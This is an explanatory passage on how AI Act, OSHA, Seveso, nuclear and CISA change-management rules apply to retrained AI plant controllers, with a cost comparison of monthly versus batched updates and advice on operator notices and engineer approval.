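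A high-risk system that the Act already covers needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* page says that changes in systems that continue to learn don't count if the provider planned them and had them assessed in advance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, suggests that retraining may count if, for example, it alters accuracy for different groups of people. It also proposes criteria that official guidance could use to decide which changes count. The legal test concerns compliance and intended purpose, not what users have learned. A planned update could therefore require no new assessment and still invalidate an operator's habits.

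CERRE also describes how updating one system can affect another that hasn't changed. After a routine update to a hospital's risk-scoring system, a second system that uses the scores to set alarm thresholds for ward patients may perform worse. In a plant, an update that makes a boiler controller run at a lower pressure could have the same effect on a learned controller in a unit that uses the steam. The operators of that unit therefore need the change notice too.

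Process safety rules are more relevant to plant operators. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires companies that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals to follow written procedures when they change technology, equipment or operating procedures. They must inform and train the affected operators before starting up the changed process. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which is one that satisfies the design specification. It doesn't mention retrained models, and a company might argue that a new policy with the same inputs, outputs and limits qualifies for the exemption. That argument looks weak if the new policy fires at 60% where the old one fired at 45%. The EU's Seveso Directive also requires sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to have procedures for planning modifications.

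Nuclear plants face stricter rules on changes. US plants have long had to check a proposed change against their safety analysis to determine whether they need the regulator's approval first. A retrained controller would presumably need the same review if the safety analysis depends on what the controller does. It is less clear how this review would work if the owner wants to retrain the model every few months.

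CISA's guidance addresses AI in plants directly, but it is voluntary. It recommends validating models regularly, watching for drift, and putting recommendations from advisory systems through the plant's existing change management. It also recommends that vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A plant that followed all this would already have most of the information for the change notice.

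### When updates come too often

Doing all this for every update may be impractical if a vendor sends a new version each month. Suppose the full preparation costs $15,000, and each monthly version saves another $10 of gas a day. Twelve preparations a year would cost $180,000, far more than the new versions would save in gas.

Combining the updates into two a year would reduce the cost to $30,000. Delaying each improvement by up to five months would lose about $9,000 in gas savings over the year. On these figures, fewer updates are clearly better. However, each combined update may disrupt more of the operators' habits at once, and the controller may fit the boiler less well as the tubes get dirty. If a serious fault appears between updates, the plant can return to an earlier version or tighten the limits instead of rushing out a new one.

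Another option is to set tighter limits on how much an update can change the controller's actions. If no update can move an action by more than 1 percentage point, operators have little to relearn each time. But twelve such updates in a year could move it by 12 points, even if none of them seemed to need a notice. Engineers should therefore measure the limit from the last version that operators trained on, not the last version installed.

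A plant can also have engineers, rather than the shift operator, approve a new version of the controller. Engineers have days to compare the two versions in a simulator, so they are better placed to judge whether a policy is good overall and whether a different action would have been better. But they can't know during a shift that a transmitter has failed or that a fitter has taken a pump apart. The operator still has to judge those situations, and Article 14 of the AI Act, where it applies, concerns oversight while the system is in use.

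It is probably most practical for engineers to approve every version and for the plant to match operators' preparation to the size of the change. If the comparison shows no important disagreement, a line in the handover log is enough. If the controller will act differently in a situation that can trip the boiler, every crew needs the notice and the simulator session. A plant that can't spare two hours per operator should postpone the update.
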